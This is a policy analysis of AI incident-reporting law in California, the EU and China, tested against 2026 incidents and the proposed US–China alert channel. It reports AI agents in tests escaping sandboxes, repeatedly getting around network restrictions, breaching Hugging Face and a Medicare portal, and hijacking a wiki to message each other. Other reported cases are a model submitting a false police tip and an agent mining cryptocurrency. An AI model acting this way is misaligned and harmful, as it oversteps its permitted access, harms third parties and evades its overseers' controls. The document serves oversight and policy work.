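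SB 53 has no leniency clause for early reporters, although the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, a federal cybersecurity law, offers a better American model. It bars federal, state and local authorities from regulating or penalising a company on the basis of information they obtained solely from its report to CISA, and it keeps the report out of evidence in court. The company remains liable if someone proves the failure by other means. The federal law is more useful than China's approach to a company that has made a serious mistake, because it protects the act of reporting, while China's approach rewards good conduct before and during the incident.

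### What the public can see

Under the reporting section of California's SB 53, reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the public cannot use records requests to obtain developers' incident reports, their assessments of risk from internal use, or reports from employees. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before they forward a report to the legislature or another agency. Legislators may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025).

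From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's attorney general must also produce a similar summary of employees' reports.

Anonymity will be hard to achieve because so few companies train models of this size. If the summary describes an agent that escaped from a test and entered another company's servers, informed readers will guess the developer. If the office removes enough detail to prevent this, other developers will learn little. The summary can also cover only incidents reported to the office. The first edition could therefore omit OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face, which fell outside SB 53, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

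Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain under the Act, and Article 55 applies this rule to reports on the most capable models. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports or a summary of them. Anyone can request Commission documents under the EU's general access law, but its exceptions for commercial interests and investigations would probably cover most of an incident report.

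China's Measures do not address publication. The Cybersecurity Law limits how officials may use the reports, since departments may use information they obtain while protecting networks only for network security. This resembles the restriction that American companies want. However, "network security" is a broad term in Chinese law, and a company would struggle to enforce the limit against the CAC. The same law requires anyone who publishes information about vulnerabilities, attacks or intrusions to follow state rules, so a Chinese company must consider whether it is allowed to publish its own account of an incident.

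The United States already has one public register of failures in automated systems. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It publishes the data with the companies' names, though companies can ask it to withhold confidential details. Details of a crash are easier to publish than details of a theft of model weights or a method of escaping a test environment, because they rarely help anyone cause another crash. Still, the register shows that a regulator can name companies and continue to receive reports, at least when reporting is compulsory.

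None of the three jurisdictions appears to have published an official count of AI incident reports by early December 2026. California's first yearly report was not yet due. The CAC's reporting centre regularly publishes totals of public complaints about illegal online content, but these are not incident reports from companies, and many are unrelated to AI.

A count would also be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that AI systems fail more often, that companies have got better at noticing failures, or that more people use the systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time. An authority that publishes totals should therefore also publish how severe the incidents were and some measure of how much people used the systems.

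### What companies disclose by themselves

The comparison of Chinese and American practice available so far covers voluntary publication. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies in the two countries for detailed public information on novel risks involving their products, services or customers. It found such information at 60 per cent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones, and concluded that American companies are far more transparent and accountable.

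The contrast is probably real, since several American developers regularly publish accounts of how criminals and foreign governments misuse their models. But the percentages are less informative than they look because the sample is small. If half of the thirty companies were American, 60 per cent would be nine companies, and replacing two of the companies sampled could change the figure noticeably. The project behind the review, AI Imperative 2030, also argues that the United States must win an AI race with China, so it has a reason to portray Chinese companies unfavourably.

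A more basic limit is that the review counted only public disclosures. A Chinese company that reported every incident to its provincial CAC office but published nothing would score zero. An American company could publish an account of foreign hackers misusing its chatbot and not disclose a failure of its own. The review is therefore weak evidence of how much each government knows. It also dates from December 2025, when China's Measures had been in force for only six weeks and SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

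American developers also share some information privately. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is unclear how much they actually share. The arrangement can warn members quickly, but smaller developers and the public hear those warnings only if the members decide to tell them.

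### The cost of a candid report

A candid report describes what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer explains how this record could help prevent the next incident by showing evaluators which behaviour to test for, standards bodies which precautions work, and insurers which controls reduce risk. But it could also save a plaintiff's lawyer months of work.

Suppose a developer reports that an engineer saw an agent's strange network traffic on Monday but nobody stopped the agent until Thursday. Other developers learn from the report to treat such traffic as an emergency, but a company whose servers the agent damaged on Wednesday also learns that the developer had two days' warning, which could decide a negligence case. The developer's lawyers will therefore want to make the sentence about Monday vaguer, which would prevent other developers from learning from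 it.

Evidence from older industries suggests that this fear affects behaviour. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. They found that individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Doctors' survey answers may not predict how a technology company will behave, but a company with more money at stake has at least as much reason to be cautious.

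Firms may also deliberately keep less documentation if they fear it will appear in later litigation, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. A regulator may then receive every report on time but learn little from them.

Vague legal definitions make evasion easier. When NHTSA investigated possible safety defects, some car makers denied the defects or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problem. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. SB 53's provision on deception leaves developers similar room for interpretation.

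Yet fear of consequences can also make companies safer. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies protected their data better. A law that removed every consequence of an embarrassing report would lose this benefit.

### Proposals to make reports more useful

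Wei and Heim conclude that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, and that a government may need a separate system for each. Regulators usually run the compulsory system. A body without the power to punish can run a voluntary one, and reporters may trust that body more. It also has less reason to avoid bad news than a regulator, which may fear that many reports will make its supervision look poor. NASA's aviation reporting system, the usual model for voluntary reporting, has received more than two million reports since 1975.

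The aviation model has not transferred easily. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also managed by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may be just as reluctant to take part, since they compete fiercely and already withhold much about their models and training data. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

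Separate systems also cost more and can overlap. In the US, 22 federal agencies already have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements between them, which makes the data hard to combine. Wei and Heim do not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis, and their cases are all American. Even so, a confidential channel for individual employees seems worth a trial, because it doesn't need their employers' agreement and could reveal failures that a company chose not to report.

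GovAI would keep the compulsory systems and make them more demanding. Its policy brief recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, which EU law does not currently require. Developers would also have to plan how to correct a failure. The authorities would check that they had done so and ensure that lessons reached the rest of the industry. The brief also recommends more reliable attribution of agents, so that a company can find out whose agent entered its servers.

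An independent investigator could ask questions that a developer would rather avoid. CSET earlier proposed a permanent agency to investigate incidents, alongside compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, shows how such an agency can reduce the legal risk of an investigation. It has no regulatory power, and federal law bars the use of its conclusions about the cause of an accident in lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can still sue, but they must prove their case with other evidence.

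Investigators would need a developer's logs and sometimes the model itself, which would give thieves another place to steal it from. They would also need to understand systems that few people outside the leading companies have worked on. A government could limit these problems by investigating only a few incidents each year and publishing a version of each report without the details an attacker could use. The follow-up checks would add recurring work, because an official would have to return months later to test whether the repair works. Attribution is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can remove the identifying marks.

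In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and co-authors focus on implementing existing law, including how to sort incident reports. Good sorting would let an emergency office find the one urgent report among fifty minor ones. Because this requires no new legal power, it is the quickest of the proposals to adopt, but it can't produce reports that the law's narrow definition excludes.

The main cost is skilled staff, who are scarce. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its writers had moved to the Californian office that receives the incident reports, another had moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. Such moves bring knowledge into government, but officials may then be judging reports from former colleagues or future employers.

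*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The UK relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee values this work but warns that cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. It also wants better protection for whistleblowers, who are often the only people able to reveal that an incident went unreported.

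A British law could strain the voluntary relationship it is meant to support, because developers might show the institute less if anything it learned could lead to a penalty. A separate regulator would therefore be a better recipient for compulsory reports. Enforcement would also be difficult, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, as the committee acknowledges. Companies that already report to the EU and California would have another form and deadline to meet, unless the UK accepted a copy of a report they had already written.

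Legal protection for companies remains the most disputed remedy. GovAI recommends only a trial of safe harbours. An earlier proposal from the think tank IAPS, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, combines protection from liability with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is stricter and would hold developers liable for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, as a backstop for their other duties.

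A law could reconcile these positions by protecting only the company's own analysis of its mistakes and still letting plaintiffs obtain the original logs and question the engineers. The protection should end if the company lied or left out something important. Concealing an incident should also cost a company far more than reporting it honestly, and a maximum penalty of $1 million is too low to ensure this for the largest developers.

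Congress could change the American rules before the states do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that combines incident reporting with independent audits and an emergency power. The bill would override state law in three areas. A single national reporting duty would spare developers from filing several state forms. But if its penalties were as low as California's, it could also prevent states from setting higher ones.

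## Incidents of 2026 tested against the rules

The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests at two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. No US law appears to have required either company to report them to a public authority. EU law probably required a report of the most serious incident, the breach of Hugging Face. The companies told other victims voluntarily, in some cases months later.

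### The breach of Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents running on these models reached the internet from 8 July and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for the answers to the test.

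Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July staff linked this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed its own part in it.

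OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal software server, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again.

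California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Because it caused no injury or catastrophe, only the provision on deception could apply. They found it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but also possible that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. The hardest condition to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm.

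KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offers a simpler explanation but goes too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke deception. OpenAI's technical report, published after Arnold and Llerena wrote, strengthens the case that the agents subverted the company's controls, since they repeatedly got around its network restrictions. Doing so does not in itself show that they deceived the people who set those restrictions.

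State officials could still investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the Alabama attorney general's office had subpoenaed OpenAI and that attorneys general in other states had also approached the company. They could do so because the incident was already public, and such investigative powers are of little use when officials don't know about an incident.

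OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, but lawyers disagree on whether it had to. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy think tank cep, points out that the AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and that the affected model was unreleased. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI had reporting duties because GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe. DIGITAL SME's view fits the facts better, because agents running on GPT-5.6 also took data from Hugging Face, though the research model carried out most of the breach. A court could still decide that an internal test of a released model, with its safeguards off, counts as research.

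The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports the broader view. Its reporting commitment applies across a model's entire lifecycle, as act legal explains, and covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition is less clear on these, and DLA Piper notes that companies have widely criticised its terms as vague.

The AI Office pursued the matter further after OpenAI's notice. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) adds that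 the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. It is unclear whether these are the requests of 24 August or later ones. The inquiry into Anthropic concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### The cases OpenAI published

OpenAI appears to read the EU duty narrowly. In September a Commission spokesperson said the company had not formally reported an incident at RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

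In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this too. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv, however, lists the wiki among the incidents that OpenAI did not report. The spokesperson's confirmation is stronger evidence because it comes from a named official. But without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

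The wiki also shows that the reporting duty poorly fits strange events without measurable harm. TNW points out that none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies to agents that behave in unintended ways but damage nothing.

In mid-September OpenAI published further cases of misbehaving agents and announced an internal framework to speed up its reporting. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers can learn from the list, and few companies have published anything comparable. But OpenAI decides which cases to include and how much detail to give, so a regulator cannot treat the list as a complete record.

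### The Medicare data portal

In June an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June, or 18 June in the United States. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. It then obtained public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

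OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the breach only because it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing.

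Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They treated it as a report of a possible software flaw and spent the next working days confirming that the flaw existed. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

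OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's response. The company says it wanted to finish investigating before it briefed the agencies in detail, and concedes that it should have shared its early findings. Waiting to finish an investigation is a common reason for late reports, and a first notice that the company could complete later would have removed that reason.

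No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to give notice. Australia had no law on AI incidents, and its privacy law requires notice only of breaches of personal information. The government set up a task force and a rapid review and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The visa applications and the false police tip

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that 20 incomplete nonimmigrant visa applications from Anthropic reached the State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic could probably have prevented the August applications if it had noticed the one in May. It told the government about the applications itself and disclosed them publicly in October, although no law appears to have required either step.

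The false tip came from a different test. On 18 July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

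Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This makes it harder to say whether the model exceeded its instructions, but the federal definition of a control incident also counts implicit limits. Hardly any operator would want a test to produce invented evidence in a murder case, so the tip probably qualifies if it was "significant".

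The police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, so it did little damage. They still called the delay "unacceptable", which The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes as criticism of the company for taking two months to report the incident. But according to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew what the model had done.

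Anthropic's report also describes models that exploited flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That will prevent more incidents than a faster notice would, though tests without live access reveal less about how agents behave online.

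### A Chinese case without a known official response

Much less is publicly known about incidents at Chinese developers. In July KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned that others, including Chinese companies, might have had incidents without disclosing them. Google's later conduct supports this warning. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

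One Chinese case is public because the developers wrote about it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a research team connected with Alibaba, describes security alerts from servers on which the team was training an agent model called ROME. Without being told to, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It is unclear whether anyone told the authorities, so the case cannot show how Chinese officials would respond to an agent that acts without instructions.

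There may have been an official response that was not made public. Chinese rules do not require the CAC to publish the reports it receives, so a company could report an incident within four hours without outsiders ever knowing. The lack of public reports is also not evidence that Chinese agents are safer, because a developer that doesn't detect incidents or doesn't publish them looks the same from outside as one that has had none. It does matter to foreign companies that use Chinese models, because they cannot learn from failures they don't know about.

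### The same events under the other rules

The table applies the reporting rules to each event as if it had happened at a company they cover. The examples are an EU provider that has signed the Code of Practice and supplies a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a Californian developer that trains models above the state's computing threshold. The dates count from the day OpenAI learned that its agents were involved.

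| Incident | Chinese network operator | EU provider | Californian developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Uncertain; if reportable, to the provincial CAC office within 4 hours | Probably reportable to the AI Office within 5 days, by 25 July | Not reportable, according to state officials |
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable; otherwise the agency reports to its ministry's cyberspace office within 2 hours | Uncertain; if reportable, to the AI Office within 5 days, by 17 August | Probably not reportable |
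| Visa applications | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| False police tip | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| Alibaba's agent | Uncertain; if reportable, to the provincial CAC office within 4 hours | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |

**Hugging Face in China.** How China's Measures would apply depends mainly on whether the direct economic loss reached 5 million yuan. Hugging Face lost control of some internal data and code, which is hard to price. OpenAI also had to rebuild a compromised group of servers and a database on its own network, and it stopped all work on the research model. Those costs could easily exceed the threshold, but the Measures do not make clear whether staff time and interrupted research count as direct losses. The authorities could also treat the attack as a relatively serious threat to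 the public interest, regardless of the financial loss.

**Medicare in China.** A Chinese agency in Services Australia's position could argue strongly that it did not have to report the breach, because the agent leaked no personal records and OpenAI found no evidence that it deleted anything. The agency would still have to check whether the non-public data counted as "important data" whose theft seriously threatened national security and social stability. Unpublished spending statistics probably would not, but a ministry might judge its own files more strictly.

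**The Medicare incident under EU rules.** The agent entered a government server without permission, which resembles the cybersecurity breaches that the Code covers, so a cautious provider would have reported it. However, the breach may not count as serious, since the agent read program files and settings and created only a small test file. The provider could also argue that an internal agent without the usual safeguards falls under the Act's exemption for research. The argument that the harm occurred outside Europe would be weaker, because Article 55, unlike Article 73, does not tie the report to the country of the incident.

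**The visa applications and the tip.** Neither event involved a break-in or caused a harm listed in the AI Act. If the police had acted on the tip, a wrongful arrest might count as an infringement of fundamental rights to which the model had indirectly led, although the Commission's draft guidance would normally require a large-scale infringement. In China, the duty to report unlawful content might cover a false tip from a public chatbot, but the rules on generative AI exempt models that a company uses only internally. Neither event damaged a network or data enough to reach the Measures' thresholds.

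**Alibaba's agent.** The main harm was to the company's own computing resources, so whether China required a report would again depend on the size of the loss. A few hours of stolen processing time would fall far below the 5 million yuan threshold, but weeks on a large cluster might reach it. The EU cell is uncertain because the agent opened a connection out of its training environment. The Code would have required a report within five days if the model had copied its own weights through that connection, but the paper describes no such copying.

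Under California's law, the Medicare case raises the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk as the Hugging Face breach, and the case for reporting it is weaker because it did less damage. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but they would have left the same gap.

### Three delays

People who complain about a late report may mean that the developer was slow to detect the event, to report it once detected, or to warn the people affected. Three of the cases have dates precise enough to separate these delays.

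| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to first notice | From notice to the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days from the start of the breach | 1 day | None; Hugging Face had already stopped the attack |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | About 36 hours before staff read the email; 9 days before the prime minister's office knew |
| Philadelphia tip | About 10 weeks | Up to about 2 weeks | None; the notice went straight to the police |

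A reporting deadline mainly shortens the delay between detection and reporting. If California's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. Under the Code's five-day limit, the report would have been due 24 days before the email. No deadline that starts at detection could have shortened the 54 days between the breach and its detection, which were the longest part of the delay.

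To shorten the first delay, a law would have to require adequate monitoring, or at least require developers to keep and search their logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it still had records of its old runs and searched them after an attack on another company. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have found nothing by August, and no reporting deadline would ever have started. Monitoring has limits, so an easy way for outsiders to reach a developer and the authorities would also help. Researchers outside OpenAI revealed the wiki takeover and the RubyGems incident.

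Requiring companies to report more kinds of events can help in cases where a deadline alone can't. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal servers. If a law had required it to report this within five days, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents began to compromise Hugging Face's systems. The report would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it at once, perhaps by asking OpenAI to keep its hacking tests offline. Still, writing it might have forced managers to reconsider the decision to resume. OpenAI admits that leaders responsible for incident response did not then understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

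The third delay depends on where the notice is sent and what it contains. OpenAI emailed the right agency but the wrong inbox, and it described a vulnerability, which gave staff little reason to treat the matter as an attack that had already happened. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, so a direct call there could have saved at least a day and a half. A legal deadline for reports to a regulator would not have fixed this, because even if OpenAI had told the AI Office by 17 August, Services Australia would have learned of the breach sooner only if OpenAI or the AI Office had also contacted Australia.

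## Whether China and the West can warn each other

When an AI failure spreads abroad, a report to the company's own authorities is not enough. One government also has to warn another, which is called cross-border notification. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working, and there was no public record of its use.

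### The US–China channel

The US and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans saw the talks as a specialised discussion of risk, while China treated them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had done with climate talks. An alert channel with the same mismatch would be slow, because a diplomat who received a technical warning would have to find an engineer who understood it.

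Later in 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The governments then went two years without formally discussing AI risks, according to an article in Concordia AI's newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the freeze. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks and wanted to use them to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese government did not confirm the schedule or the aim.

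Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. It covered AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

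China accepted the idea within a week. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The Chinese government confirmed both points the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". If the US later limits the term to the most advanced models, the two sides could disagree about what the channel covers.

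On 10 November Bessent told a gala in New York that each government could use the channel to warn the other promptly when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to compare how they review advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A serious incident is a broader category than a national security threat, so either the US had broadened its description of the trigger since September or Bessent was speaking less precisely.

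Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted in November that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. A spoken summary by one side is a weak basis for an alert system, because operators need to know exactly what to send.

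| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Channel for incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Trigger | "Serious" incidents involving either side's models, according to Bessent | No public definition |
| Office that runs the channel | Not announced | Not announced |
| Time limit for a warning or a reply | None announced; Bessent speaks of quick alerts | None announced |
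| What the recipient has to do | Not announced | Not announced |
| Channel in operation | No announcement apparent | No announcement apparent |

### Who wants the channel and who doubts it

American supporters of contact mostly want it to be narrow and regular. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue for this in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment also favour it. Officials who have exchanged routine messages for a year know which office to call and how the other side words a warning, so they don't have to learn this while an incident spreads.

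Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, doubt that Beijing would use such a channel in good faith. Recent history partly supports them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. China may also close this channel to show displeasure, perhaps when the other side most needs it.

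Supporters can reply that China closed political and military channels, and that technical staff could keep working below that level. This is only partly convincing, because China also suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. A better reply is that an unanswered warning leaves the United States roughly where it would have been without the channel, provided that the message contained no secrets and American officials did not count on an answer.

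Chinese experts were cautiously in favour when the talks restarted in May. In Concordia AI's summary of Chinese experts' views, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends focusing on narrow areas of shared risk. Her examples include communication about AI incidents, joint or parallel exercises, and talks on terminology. She warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons and add civilian risks that cross borders, such as loss of control over AI agents.

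Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning between the two countries, but on conditions. The exchange should be reciprocal, and China would not join a compliance system that the United States had defined alone. It should cover only high-risk matters, so that neither side can use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. It should also remain open to developing countries. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a paper from Fudan, credits the May summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. These are scholars' opinions, not government policy, but they overlap with the American proposals on incident communication, so the two governments could start there.

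Beijing presents the channel as a supplement to wider cooperation. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, a journalist at a press briefing on 28 September suggested that the channel reflected the American preference for limited safety alerts more than China's support for multilateral rules. The foreign ministry spokesperson neither accepted nor rejected that description. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported him as saying that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance and was also willing to keep talking to Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. A channel limited to warnings fits both positions because it creates no institution and sets no rules for companies.

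Trade disputes could still interrupt it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the leaders left their disagreements over AI chips unresolved, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American chip restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. Keeping chips out of the September proposal was sensible because, if either side makes warnings depend on progress in trade talks, an engineer's urgent message may be delayed.

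### Obstacles to a warning

American and Chinese laws require companies to report different events, so each government may not learn of incidents the other would consider urgent. The two countries can fix this without harmonising their laws by agreeing on a separate trigger for cross-border notifications, based on whether an incident is likely to spread to the other country. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

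A shared trigger does not help if a government does not know about the incident. An escaped agent that has done no measurable damage could go unreported in both China and the US, and the gap is larger in the US, which has no federal reporting duty. Both governments would need to require domestic reporting of any AI agent that is out of control and may cross a border.

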